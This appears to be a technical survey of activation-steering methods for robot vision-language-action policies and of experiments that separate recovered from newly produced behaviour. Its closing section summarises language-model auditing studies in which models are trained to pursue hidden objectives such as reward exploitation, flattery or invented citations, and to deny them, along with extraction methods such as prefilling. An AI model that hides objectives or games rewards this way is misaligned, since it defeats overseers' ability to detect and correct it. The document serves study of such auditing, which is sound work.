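The fitted direction v may mostly represent where the hand is now rather than where the policy will move it next, because the cameras and joint readings show a raised arm during a high carry. Adding v could then have the opposite of the intended effect, because a policy whose activations indicate a low hand may keep lifting. Averaging only over moments before the lift, when all three styles look alike, would avoid this but leave far fewer examples.

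### Linear observers and the smallest correction

Buurmeijer and colleagues fit their directions by regression. They average a layer's activations over all token positions to get a single vector x, and predict a measured quantity ξ from it:

ξ̂ = W · x + b.

An observer estimates a quantity from the policy's activations, such as the hand's height or the upward movement in the next action chunk. Least squares on pairs of activations and measurements gives its weights W and bias b. For yes-or-no features, the observer is a classifier of the same form.

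The researchers fitted observers to OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, and tested them on a held-out tenth of the data. The observers for hand position reached an R² between 0.81 and 1.00, where 1 means perfect prediction. This is not very surprising for the π models, which can receive the robot's state as input. Observers for the next action did much worse, and their scores were about a third lower on DROID than on LIBERO. One explanation the researchers offer is that policies trained on people's varied demonstrations represent actions less simply, though real recordings are also noisier. In either case, a direction is easier to fit to the arm's current position than to its next movement, so an operator looking for a direction that controls movement could easily end up with one that tracks position.

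To steer, the operator sets a range from ξ_min to ξ_max. If the prediction is already in the range, the controller does nothing. If it is too high, the controller adds

u = (ξ_max − ξ̂) W / ‖W‖²

to every token's activations at that layer, and if it is too low, ξ_min takes the place of ξ_max. This is the smallest change that brings the prediction back into the range. Suppose the observer predicts a lift of 16 cm, the limit is 10 cm, and ‖W‖² is 4 (invented numbers, in metres). Then u = −0.06W/4 = −0.015W, and the new prediction is 0.16 − 0.015 × 4 = 0.10. A value vector with its coefficient fixed at 10 has no such adjustment. However, the formula only guarantees what the observer will predict. Whether the arm obeys depends on how the rest of the network uses W.

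In a test on π0 and π0-FAST, Buurmeijer and colleagues added αW at one layer at a time and measured the change in the policy's output over 50 LIBERO episodes. Larger values of α generally changed the corresponding part of the action more, for all six continuous dimensions and with both ways of generating actions. The gripper's open-or-close command responded less regularly. Adding αW in late layers had less effect, possibly because the activations there are larger, so an addition of the same size changes them proportionally less.

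### Lift, grasp and choice of object

The closed-loop tests used π0.5. In LIBERO's Spatial suite, the arm had to keep its lift below 10 cm or above 20 cm while carrying an object. With observer-based steering, it met each limit far more often than it did without steering, and task success stayed high. Prompting made no meaningful difference.

Steering with value vectors satisfied the upper limit in about 74% of rollouts and the lower limit in none. The UR5 experiment showed the same asymmetry, with "low" having an effect and "high" having little. The result here is more ambiguous because, unlike the UR5 experiment, this comparison did not include random vectors to show how often any disturbance would keep the arm down.

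The researchers also tried drawing up to 100 candidate action chunks at each decision and executing one that met the limit, if any did. This satisfied each limit in fewer than 10% of rollouts. The unsteered policy therefore seldom proposes the lifts below 10 cm or above 20 cm that steering produced. Clipping the commanded motion also worked well, although the lower limit needed a margin of 4 cm. An operator who only wants to limit height may therefore not need to steer the activations.

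Clipping is less help with the way a hand takes hold of something. The other tests concerned grasps and choices between objects, with 100 simulated rollouts per method for the wine bottle and 50 on a real arm for each of the rest:

| Preferred behaviour | Unsteered | Prompting | Value vectors | Observer steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Holding a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
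| Choosing a banana over a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choosing a glass bowl over a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The mug task is the closest example of a latent behaviour. The policy picked up the mug successfully with either grasp, and in 7 of its 50 unsteered rollouts it used the handle without being asked. Observer steering made the handle grasp about five times as common. Better wording also helped, so instructions could elicit the grasp to some extent. The experiment does not establish which stage of training the grasp came from.

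Buurmeijer and colleagues reused the unsteered rollouts to fit the observers, so for the mug, one of the two categories had only seven examples. With 2,048 numbers in each activation vector, a linear observer can fit almost any labelling of 50 rollouts, so a good fit on those rollouts would mean little. The change in the grasp is much better evidence that W was useful, though a comparison with random directions of the same length would have strengthened it.

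On the oven task, value vectors raised the rate at which the π0.5 policy chose the glass bowl from 48% to 94%, so π0.5 can respond to them in at least some cases. Its architecture therefore seems a less likely reason for the failed attempt to steer by colour, which also used a π0.5 policy.

### Averaging a task's demonstrations

An observer needs a measurement for every example. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, needs only a set of demonstrations of the same task. He runs π0 on 20 of them and records, at every moment i, the activations h(i) at the positions of the instruction's words, in all layers but the last. The average over all N moments,

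T = (1/N) Σ h(i),

is the task's text latent. It has the same shape as the activations, so Li can add it back while the policy runs.

To find out how much T contains of a task, he replaced the instruction with spaces and added T at every step. The figures for the original instruction are π0's official results. Each of the other figures covers ten tasks, with ten rollouts per task.

| Input to π0 | Object suite | Goal suite | Spatial suite |
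|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| Blank instruction | 28% | 16% | 23% |
| Blank instruction plus T | 94% | 82% | 81% |

The text latent restored most of the lost success. But Li computes it from activations at the instruction's positions, so it contains the network's representation of the instruction as well as any information drawn from the images. The result shows that researchers can store the effect of an instruction and put it back later, but not that the text latent holds any behaviour the instruction could not produce.

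Li's other experiment goes further. π0 could put cream cheese in a bowl and put the bowl on top of a cabinet, but it usually failed when told to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. To combine two learned tasks, he starts with the text latent of one and moves gradually to the other. His formula simplifies to

h ← h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂),

with α rising from 0 to 1 during the rollout. At the start, the policy gets a full push towards task 1 and away from task 2. The push shrinks to nothing halfway through, then grows in the opposite direction. On 20 new combinations, this raised π0's success rate from 9% to 83%. None of the other VLAs that Li tested without the method exceeded 21%.

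The fine-tuning data contained the separate movements, and π0 could combine them, but instructing it to do so rarely worked. Li still had to provide a lot of guidance, choosing which two tasks to combine and when to switch, and shortening the switching time for one task in which the objects were close together.

The same method could in principle separate the penguin styles. Every recording has the same instruction, so subtracting the text latent of the high carries from the text latent of the low carries would cancel much of the instruction's contribution. The remainder would come from the images and the robot's state, which affect the activations at the word positions. This difference would have the same weakness as v, because the images also show how high the arm already is.

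Li also found that when he asked the VLAs for an object, they tended to reach for the place where it had been in training, even if it was now somewhere else. A text latent for picking up the cream cheese may therefore encode little more than going to a certain spot on the table.

### Replaying the activations of another rollout

Grant and colleagues tested this directly by removing the averaging. They recorded a policy's activations during a successful rollout of one task, then used them to overwrite its activations, moment by moment, in a different scene with a different instruction. The policy should reach for the cup in the new scene if it represented the task as "pick up the cup", but repeat the original path if it represented the task as a path through space.

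π0.5 repeated the path. The researchers overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers and compared the resulting actions with those of both tasks. Leaving out moments that were too close to call, the actions resembled the recorded task in 99.6% of cases and the current one in almost none. A random direction of the same size had no such effect.

The result varied between architectures. X-VLA scored 99.8%, although 60% of its moments could not be clearly matched to either task, and OpenVLA-OFT scored 96.4%. SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, two other VLAs with separate action experts, scored 52.1% and 57.0%, where 50% means no preference for either task. All five models nearly always failed the task they were supposed to do, so in SmolVLA and GR00T the injected activations disrupted the policy without reliably replacing its behaviour.

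Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm. When they injected activations from block stacking, the arm started stacking blocks in all 26 trials in which the instruction was to put a plush toy in a bowl. When they injected activations from the toy task during block-stacking trials, it went for the toy in 18 of 26. The arm started the uninstructed task only once across four control conditions of 23 to 25 trials each, two without injection and two with random directions. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it was in the recording. Without injection, the arm went to the object's new position. With injection, it went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed its hand there even if nothing was in it to grasp.

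An operator could presumably make the penguin policy carry the toy low by replaying the activations from a low carry. But if the toy had moved, the arm might miss it, so this would be closer to playing back a recording than to controlling the carrying style.

On four of the five architectures, changing the backbone's activations at the instruction's positions restored the choice of task when the instruction was missing, which agrees with Li's results on π0. The edit had no effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert. Grant and colleagues conclude that the backbone mostly represents the goal and the action expert the path. If the policy settles on a carrying height before the lift, the backbone may represent it along with the goal, but if height is only a property of the path, editing the backbone may not change it.

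### Scaling the features of a sparse autoencoder

Averages and recordings mix together everything that was happening at the time. A sparse autoencoder might separate it. Jin and colleagues trained SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA, and edited single features by multiplying their strength z_i by a scale α. They then added only the resulting change to the original activations:

h′ = h + (α − 1) z_i d_i,

where d_i is the feature's direction. With α = 0 the feature disappears, and with α = 1 nothing changes. If the feature is inactive at some moment, z_i is zero and the edit has no effect then. A feature that was active only during the carry would leave the grasp alone, which is an advantage over a value vector with a fixed coefficient.

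Adding only the change matters because an SAE's reconstruction is imperfect. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with the reconstruction at layer 16, its success rate fell from 68% to zero, even though the SAE accounted for 99.9% of the variance. Small errors can move an action token into the wrong bin, and these mistakes build up over a rollout. π0.5 tolerated the same replacement at every layer tested.

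To find features worth editing, they looked for sharp changes in the path of the hand, grouped similar moments from different rollouts, and ranked features by how abruptly their activity changed around those moments. Setting one feature at a time to zero had very different effects in different parts of the policies:

| Where the feature was | Success before | Highest-ranked features at zero | Random active features at zero |
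|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68% | 49% | 69% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 97% | 94–96% | 96% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 96% | 0–15% | 73–96% |

Single features in π0.5's backbone hardly mattered, but almost every prominent feature in its action expert was indispensable. Neither result helps much with changing a style. Grant and colleagues similarly found that removing a single feature usually did little in X-VLA, OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA, but in most layers of the action-generating parts of π0.5 and GR00T, it led to failure in at least 40% of the feature-task combinations they tested.

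Part of the damage comes from pushing the activations at all. When Jin and colleagues applied pushes of equal size in π0.5's action expert, success fell from 99% to 77% with a ranked SAE feature and to 89% with a random direction. Only 0 to 2 of the five highest-ranked features matched between SAEs trained with different random seeds, so an operator who trained a new SAE might have to repeat the search.

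Milder changes gave a more encouraging result. Jin and colleagues measured how high π0.5 lifted a bowl in two LIBERO tasks, and tried scales from 0 to 2 on three ranked and three random features per task. At a scale of 1.5, one feature raised the average lift by 6.1 cm over 30 rollouts and another by 7.2 cm over 20, and all 50 rollouts succeeded. The 6.1 cm increase came from a randomly sampled feature, so the ranking played no part in finding it.

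These were also the best of the features they tried, and choosing the best tends to exaggerate an effect. In a later test with newly trained SAEs and 30 new starting positions per task, the increase was only 0.9 cm for a bowl, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 1.5 cm. The lift was still 2.2 cm higher than with a random feature at the same scale, so amplifying random features lowered the lift by about 1.3 cm. For a carton of milk, the chosen feature did no better than a random one. Disturbing this policy can therefore lower its lifts a little, which may account for some of the apparent success of steering towards "low". On the UR5, however, random vectors had little effect.

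The bowl feature also could only adjust a movement that the policy was already making, not produce it by itself. When given an unrelated instruction, π0.5 still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 rollouts, and amplifying the feature did not increase the lift.

The timing of suppression also mattered. In tasks that π0.5 had completed from the same starting positions, removing a ranked feature for the whole rollout cut success to 17%. Removing it for only the last 30 steps before completion cut success to 71%, and removing it for an earlier 30-step stretch when it was most active cut success to 58%. An edit limited to the carrying phase might therefore reduce success less than one that runs throughout, though nobody has tested this with an amplified feature.

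On the physical arm that approached coloured chips, suppressing features in the action expert's last layer moved the hand away from the colour named in the instruction. This weakened the policy's response to its instruction but did not let the researchers reliably control which colour the arm approached.

### Features with several dimensions

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature a single direction. Height is a poor fit for this, because low, medium and high are positions on a scale, and an SAE may divide the scale among several unrelated-looking features. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces each direction with a block of several. The reconstruction is

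x̂ = Σ z_g D_g,

where z_g is now a short list of numbers (three in most of the experiments) and D_g holds the same number of directions. The network keeps the blocks with the largest z_g and sets the rest to zero. The length of z_g indicates how strongly the feature is present, and its position within the block can indicate which version of the feature it is.

The researchers trained these block-sparse featurizers and comparable SAEs on about 50 million activations per layer, keeping every token separate, whereas Swann and colleagues had averaged over tokens in their main experiments. Averaging can destroy information that a policy needs. Grant and colleagues found that replacing π0.5's activations with those from an SAE trained on averages cut success from 81% to 3%, though X-VLA did better with averages. Buurmeijer and colleagues could still steer π0.5 with averaged activations, because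 they used the average only to compute the correction and left the differences between tokens in place.

One block in π0.5 varied with the hand's position in all three dimensions during an episode, although the policy receives joint angles, not hand position. That block would be an obvious candidate for controlling height, but the steering tests were about which object the robot picks up.

Those tests used MolmoAct2, another VLA, with two objects at opposite ends of a table. The researchers asked for one object and searched for a small set of features that would send the arm to the other. As a yardstick, they replaced the full activations with those from a run that aimed at the other object, and then measured how much of that shift the features reproduced in new conditions:

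| Where they edited | Blocks needed | Shift reproduced | SAE features needed | Shift reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's name, early layer | 2.2 | 84% | 3.5 | 82% |
| Parts of the image, middle layer | 20.4 | 85% | 36.3 | 97% |
| The position that leads to the action, late layer | 1.0 | 99.7% | 1.0 | 98% |

The block edits change fewer units than the SAE edits (2.2 blocks against 3.5 features) but more numbers, because each block has three numbers. For the image edits, the SAE also generalised better to new conditions.

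The blocks did better than SAE features in closed loop. The robot had to put a target object in a basket, and the researchers edited the object's name throughout the rollout, in 60 trials with random object positions. With the blocks, the robot went for the other object every time and finished the task in 56 trials. With SAE features, it chose the other object in 53 and finished in 45. But an operator could get the same behaviour by naming the other object, so it is not latent. The tests also don't show whether a block can move a carry from low to medium to high.

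### From a feature to its training data

A feature can also help find the recordings that taught a behaviour. The featurizer paper studies how π0.5 usually reopens its gripper and tries again after closing it on nothing. The researchers labelled 81 moments of this from their own rollouts, along with 25 moments of successful grasping. One block was active in 56 of the 81 and in none of the 25.

They ran DROID through the network and found moments of similar activity in 4,866 of its 74,604 episodes. They then fine-tuned the base version of π0.5 on DROID, ignoring the training loss only where an action chunk overlapped one of these moments, which removed 1.38% of the action tokens from training. For comparison, they trained other policies while ignoring a similar amount of data chosen at random or by other methods.

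To test the policies, the researchers closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long it took to reopen. The average rose from 3.1 seconds with ordinary training to 12.9 seconds with the selected moments left out, according to the paper's table, which covers 15 trials per policy. (The text gives 1.9 and 14.3 seconds, from five trials.) Leaving out random moments gave 4.3 seconds, and the best of the other methods gave 5.7. In normal use, the policy trained without the selected moments completed all 20 of its trials, so the missing data did no visible harm.

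*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* describes this as removing the behaviour, but the gripper eventually reopened. The base model may have learned to reopen it before this fine-tuning. The block also missed 25 of the 81 labelled moments, so some examples probably stayed in the training data.

Still, a policy can learn to reopen the gripper without any DROID instruction mentioning it, and this experiment links the behaviour to particular recordings. The penguin experiment included no such comparison. Training a second policy without the low carries would take far less compute than the DROID comparison, which trained each policy for 25,000 steps on 32 high-end processors.

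### Someone has to measure the behaviour first

Some methods steer towards success, which is easy to record. According to Grant and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2026) raised the success rates of π0.5, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5 by pushing one layer's activations towards a subspace computed from successful rollouts. This method can't select a carrying style if every style succeeds, because low and high carries would both help define the subspace.

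Fitting a direction to a style requires examples sorted by that style. Recordings can be sorted by height and speed using the joint positions in the robot's log. For the mug, a person or a program had to identify the grasp used in each rollout. If two operators gripped with different force and the robot had no force sensor, the difference might still affect what the policy learned, but nobody could sort the recordings by it.

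An SAE can be trained without labels, but researchers still need labels or measurements to decide which features to use. Jin and colleagues had to measure bowl height to discover which features affected it. Their automatic ranking relies on the path of the hand, and they acknowledge that it would miss an object slipping in the gripper if that path stayed the same.

The choice of examples also matters. Buurmeijer and colleagues took theirs from unsteered rollouts, which works only if the policy sometimes shows the behaviour unprompted. If a penguin policy never carried low, its rollouts would contain no examples of the behaviour to fit a direction to. The operator could instead run the 25 low recordings through the policy's network, as Li does with demonstrations, but the activations would then come from situations that the policy does not reach when it controls the arm.

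## How to tell recovery from a newly produced behaviour

Suppose that amplifying the "low" vectors makes an arm carry the penguin at 12 cm instead of 24 cm (invented heights). Steering may have selected the low carry that the policy learned from its 25 low recordings, which would be recovery. It may instead have used a connection between "low" and movement that the model learned before fine-tuning, which would lower the arm whatever the recordings showed. Or steering may have disrupted the policy, so that the arm no longer lifts as far as it should. All three explanations fit the 12 cm height, but they predict different results in other tests.

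### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Learned style | Earlier connection | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same steering on a policy trained without low carries | Little effect | Similar effect | Similar effect |
| Random vectors that push equally hard | Little effect | Little effect | Similar effect |
| Stronger steering | More low rollouts, then no further change | Lower and lower carries | More failures |
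| Height of the steered carries | Same as the low recordings | Any height, including ones nobody demonstrated | Scattered |
| Task success | About the same as without steering | Falls if the arm goes too low | Falls |

The test with stronger steering needs no extra training. If the demonstrators carried the toy at 10, 20 and 30 cm, a policy that has learned three separate styles should switch to 10 cm and stay there as the strength rises. If steering instead acts through an earlier connection, nothing should hold the height at 10 cm, so it should fall smoothly through 17 and 13 cm and might keep falling until the toy drags along the table. Any method will damage the policy if the steering is strong enough, so the test is informative only below that strength.

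The explanations can also be true together. In the earlier example, the policy either turns towards the basket or lifts further as the hand rises through 10 cm. A weak connection from pretraining might be enough to make it turn, and it would then continue with the low carry it learned from the recordings. The word's effect would come from pretraining and the movement from fine-tuning. This still counts as recovery, because steering selects something the policy learned in fine-tuning. An experiment therefore has to establish whether the behaviour depends on the low recordings, but not where the network learned what "low" means.

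### Training with and without the low recordings

In the most direct experiment, the researchers fine-tune two copies of the same model, one on 25 low, 25 medium and 25 high carries and the other on 75 medium carries. Everything else stays the same, including the starting weights, the instruction, the number of training steps and the range of object positions. They then run each policy with the "low" vectors, with random vectors and without steering, which makes six groups of rollouts.

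Let Y be the average carry height in a group. The effect of the low and high recordings on steering is the difference-in-differences

D = (Y_varied,low − Y_varied,random) − (Y_medium,low − Y_medium,random).

The first bracket gives the effect of the "low" vectors beyond that of random ones in the policy trained on varied carries. The second gives the same quantity for the policy trained only on medium carries. An invented set of results, in centimetres, might look like this:

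| Fine-tuning data | No steering | Random vectors | "Low" vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 low, 25 medium, 25 high | 24 | 23 | 12 |
| 75 medium | 20 | 19 | 16 |

D = (12 − 23) − (16 − 19) = −8. In the policy trained on varied carries, steering lowered the arm by 12 cm. Random vectors account for 1 cm of this. Another 3 cm appeared in the medium-only policy, which never trained on a low carry, so it probably reflects an earlier connection. The remaining 8 cm depended on the varied recordings. If the "low" vectors had instead lowered the medium-only policy's arm from 19 to 8 cm, D would be zero, and the low recordings would have made no difference to steering's effect.

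The groups without steering cancel out of the formula, but they are still needed to show how much the random vectors changed the carry and whether the two policies started from different heights. A policy that normally carries at 24 cm has more room to go down than one that carries at 20 cm, which could inflate D. A third policy, trained on about 38 medium and 37 high carries, would help because it should carry at a more similar height and lacks only the low recordings.

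Varied recordings could also make a policy easier to steer. Training on several heights might teach the network to control height as a continuous quantity, and steering could then lower the arm without selecting one of the demonstrated styles. D would still be negative even then. Steering a policy trained only on medium and high carries would partly test this, because that policy also learns to vary its height. If steering lowers its carries to 10 cm as well, the low recordings were not needed to reach that height.

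The choice of vectors must not favour either policy. Researchers could choose the six "low" vectors from the base model, before fine-tuning, and steer the same six in both copies. If they chose the vectors separately for each policy, a difference in the results might come from that choice.

Random vectors need similar care, because a randomly drawn direction may barely affect a network's later layers, which makes it a weak control (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*). For their own control in language models, Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran the base model on ordinary chat data and subtracted the activations at two randomly chosen positions, which gives a direction the network probably uses. The robot version would subtract the activations at two random moments of an unrelated task and scale the result to match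 the push from the "low" vectors. For value vectors, the simplest improvement is to draw several random sets from the same layers as the "low" set.

If D is near zero, the policy may still have learned the low carry, because the "low" vectors might be the wrong ones. Researchers could test for this by also steering with a direction fitted to the recordings themselves, as the difference between low and high carries. If that direction lowers the arm only in the policy trained on varied carries, and the "low" vectors have no effect in either policy, then the low carry is recoverable, but not by steering with the "low" vectors.

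### Demonstrated range and task success

Researchers can also check whether the steered movement resembles the recordings by measuring both in the same way, for example by the hand's maximum height between grasp and release. If the 25 low carries in the recordings peaked between 8 and 12 cm, a steered carry that peaks at 10 cm is consistent with recovery, but one that peaks at 4 cm is a new behaviour.

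A match in height is weak evidence by itself, because an arm that fails to lift properly can also stay at 10 cm. The rest of the path is harder to match by accident. For each steered rollout, researchers could find the most similar low recording and calculate the average distance between the two paths. They could then do the same for each low recording, using the other 24. If steered rollouts are about as close to the low recordings as those recordings are to one another, the policy is reproducing the demonstrated style in some detail. Researchers would first have to correct for small changes in object position, for instance by measuring each path from where the arm grasped the toy.

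The natural baseline for task success is the same policy, unsteered, starting from the same object positions. The low recordings all end with the toy in the basket, so a policy that has learned them well should succeed about as often with a low carry as with any other. A large drop in success suggests disturbance but is not conclusive, because the policy may have learned a style badly. For example, Zhang and colleagues restored a missing mode by changing how they trained the policy, and it succeeded only 40% of the time.

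A high success rate doesn't prove recovery. A policy could use an earlier connection to carry the toy low and still put it in the basket every time. Ten successes in ten rollouts also don't rule out a substantial failure rate, since a policy that fails 26% of the time would still succeed in all ten about 5% of the time.

### How many rollouts it takes

Häon and colleagues ran ten rollouts per condition on the UR5. A common standard for a reliable test is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. With n rollouts in each of two groups and a standard deviation of σ within each group, the smallest difference that meets this standard is about

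(1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n).

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 is the extra margin needed to pass it 80% of the time. For n = 10, this gives 2.80 × 0.447σ = 1.25σ. The exact figure is slightly higher, about 1.3 standard deviations, because researchers must estimate σ from only 20 rollouts. If the true difference were one standard deviation, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about 44% of the time.

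The difference-in-differences is harder to detect because it combines four averages, each with its own error. Its smallest detectable value is about 2.80 × σ√(4/n), or 1.8σ for n = 10. If carries in the invented example have a standard deviation of 4 cm, the smallest detectable value is just over 7 cm, so 10 rollouts per group would probably be enough to detect the 8 cm effect. Detecting a 4 cm effect would take about 32 rollouts in each of the four groups.

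These figures assume that heights are spread evenly around their average. If a policy switches between separate styles, counting the low rollouts may be better, but ten rollouts are few for this too. For example, if 3 of 10 unsteered rollouts and 8 of 10 steered ones are low, Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives p = 0.07.

More rollouts can't compensate for having only one trained policy of each kind. Two policies trained on the same recordings can behave differently, as Zhang and colleagues found when ten copies of one policy each settled on a preferred direction. Let τ be how much the steering effect varies between training runs, as a standard deviation, and let k be the number of policies trained on each dataset. The standard error of D is then

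√[(2/k)(τ² + 2σ²/n)].

With τ = 3 cm (also invented), σ = 4 cm and n = 10, the standard error is 4.9 cm for one policy per dataset and 2.2 cm for five. An 8 cm effect would be convincing only with five. With one policy per dataset, even unlimited rollouts would leave a standard error of 4.2 cm, and τ would be impossible to estimate. Training five policies on each dataset is feasible because LoRA fine-tuning on 75 recordings takes little compute. The main demand is robot time, since ten policies with three steering conditions and ten rollouts per condition require 300 rollouts.

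### The published robot results

None of the steering experiments covered so far included a matching policy trained without the relevant variation. Their controls and success rates still make some explanations less likely:

| Result | Evidence about disturbance | Explanations still open |
|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST carries the penguin lower with "low" vectors | One random set had little effect | Learned style or earlier connection |
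| π0-FAST predicts smaller movements with "slow" vectors | One random set had little effect, but the steered policy never moved the arm | All three |
| OpenVLA moves further with "fast" than with "slow" vectors | No random vectors | All three |
| OpenVLA-OFT carries a bowl slightly lower with "up" neurons | No random neurons, and success fell on other tasks | Mainly disturbance |
| π0.5 holds a mug by its handle more often | No random directions, but the unsteered policy used the same grasp in 7 of 50 rollouts | Grasp learned in fine-tuning or earlier |
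| π0.5 lifts a bowl higher with one SAE feature | Random features lowered the lift, and steered rollouts succeeded | Learned movement or earlier connection |

For the penguin, the power calculation weakens the negative results more than the positive one. The random and "high" vectors seemed to have little effect, but with ten rollouts either set could have lowered the carry by a full standard deviation without the difference being statistically significant. If the "low" vectors produced a clear difference with only ten rollouts, that difference was probably large compared with the usual variation between carries. The result therefore favours an effect specific to "low", but it doesn't show whether that effect depended on the 25 low recordings.

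The mug experiment gives better evidence that the steered behaviour already existed, because the policy sometimes used the handle without steering. In the same researchers' lifting experiment, the unsteered policy rarely proposed the lifts that steering produced, so steering was probably doing more than choosing among the lifts the policy normally makes. LIBERO's recordings may still contain lifts of those heights. Measuring the recorded lifts would show whether they do, without new rollouts.

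The small trained adapters of Tcheng and Zhu fail the range test most clearly. Two adapters with 256 trainable parameters raised the style score by 2.93 and 5.78 on the tasks they trained on, with success rates of 93% and 92%. Nine in ten unsteered carries fall within a band one unit wide on this score, so the adapters moved the carry roughly three and six band widths above the median. They were trained on a reward for carrying higher, and they appear to have produced a new movement. The change is too large to be a selection from the policy's existing styles, and it is unlikely to be mere disturbance because the arm still completed the tasks.

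One experiment in the work on block-sparse featurizers compared π0.5 policies trained with and without moments when the gripper reopened after a missed grasp. The policy trained without them was slower to reopen its gripper after a miss. The researchers had used a feature to identify these moments, but they did not steer the two policies with it. If amplifying that feature made the gripper reopen quickly only in the policy trained on those moments, that would be good evidence of recovery.

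### Language models with a known hidden behaviour

Researchers have extended this kind of control in language models by training a model to behave in a particular way and to deny it when asked, then testing whether someone else can discover the behaviour. Because they trained the behaviour in, they know the right answer and can compare the model with the original.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four human teams could discover a model's hidden objective without being told it beforehand. The objective was to exploit flaws in the reward that the model received in training. Three of the teams discovered it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). A test like this is hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't take part again. Later studies mostly use another language model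 as the auditor.

#### Secrets and the untrained model

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without stating it. "Gold" does not appear in this model's training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints. Another follows instructions written in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, but does not reveal what they mean. The last answers questions as if it knows whether the user is a man or a woman, but denies knowing.

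Before trying to extract the secrets, they checked that the models had learned them. For example, they asked the first model to give hints about any word, and it consistently chose its secret word. The original models scored at or near chance on such tests. The penguin experiment has no equivalent check of whether the trained arm ever carries low without steering.

The most effective method was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer ("My secret is:") and the model continues. A related method has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Both methods revealed the secret more than 90% of the time when it was the encoded instructions or the user's gender. They worked less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word.

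Reading the model's activations also helped the auditor, though less. One technique, the logit lens, converts activations in a middle layer into a list of likely next tokens, much as researchers read value vectors. Cywiński and colleagues found that the same readings from the original model did not help the auditor or even misled it, except on the Base64 task, where they helped slightly because the original model could already decode some Base64. The useful information about the secret word and the user's gender therefore came from fine-tuning, while part of the Base64 ability was there before, and this distinction is the one that matters for the penguin policy.

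They also added random noise to the activations, in case this disrupted whatever kept the secret hidden. This helped only a little, mainly because some less coherent answers happened to contain clues, such as an emoji associated with one gender. Random noise can therefore occasionally expose a trained behaviour, but it doesn't reliably target it.

An earlier proof of concept, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), recovered a secret word both with and without access to the model's activations.

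#### Subtracting the original model

Minder and colleagues found a way to compute a steering direction without knowing what the model had learned. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = mean(h_fine-tuned − h_original).

They then added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions, and the answers resembled the fine-tuning data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a steered model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks and doubling your return.

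To measure how useful this was, they gave the results to an auditing agent, a language model that could also question the original and fine-tuned models. The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models:

| What the agent had | Broad purpose of the training | Most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

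This is a large gain over prompting, but it can't all be attributed to steering, because the agent also had lists of tokens computed from δ.

The method works because narrow training data share something that the model comes to represent all the time. When Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the activations along δ with the original model's values, the fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their own training data and, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting unrelated text. Doing the same along control directions had almost no effect on average in most cases. Mixing the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary text weakened the traces so much that the agents no longer reliably found even the broad purpose of the fine-tuning. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier draft of their study, where they had not mixed in unrelated chats and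 reading the activations was unrealistically effective at revealing the secret word.

#### Fourteen behaviours and several methods

Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviours, using 56 models that each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring one country's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess to it. An auditing agent investigated each model 16 times with each method. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as successful if any guess was right.

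| Method available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuing many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus writing many user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best methods, another language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same methods did no better than chat.

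The honesty direction came from the difference in activations between an honest and a dishonest answer. Models steered with it often confessed to bad behaviour they did not have, and the agent became less successful because it followed these false leads. This is the language-model equivalent of mistaking a newly produced behaviour for a recovered one. Recognising the confessions as false required knowing what each model had learned.

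Another direction, taken from the difference between prefilled answers that invite a confession and ordinary openings, did better, beating chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The effect of using activations also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged over five methods that use activations, success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. It hardly changed for models trained on example conversations. With the stronger training against confessing, these methods did slightly worse than chat for both kinds of model.

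### What carries over to robots

The harder cases in *AuditBench* are more like a robot policy because those models also learned from examples rather than descriptions. A behaviour learned from descriptions is easier to find, perhaps because the documents connect it with words, whereas the penguin recordings don't describe their heights in words.

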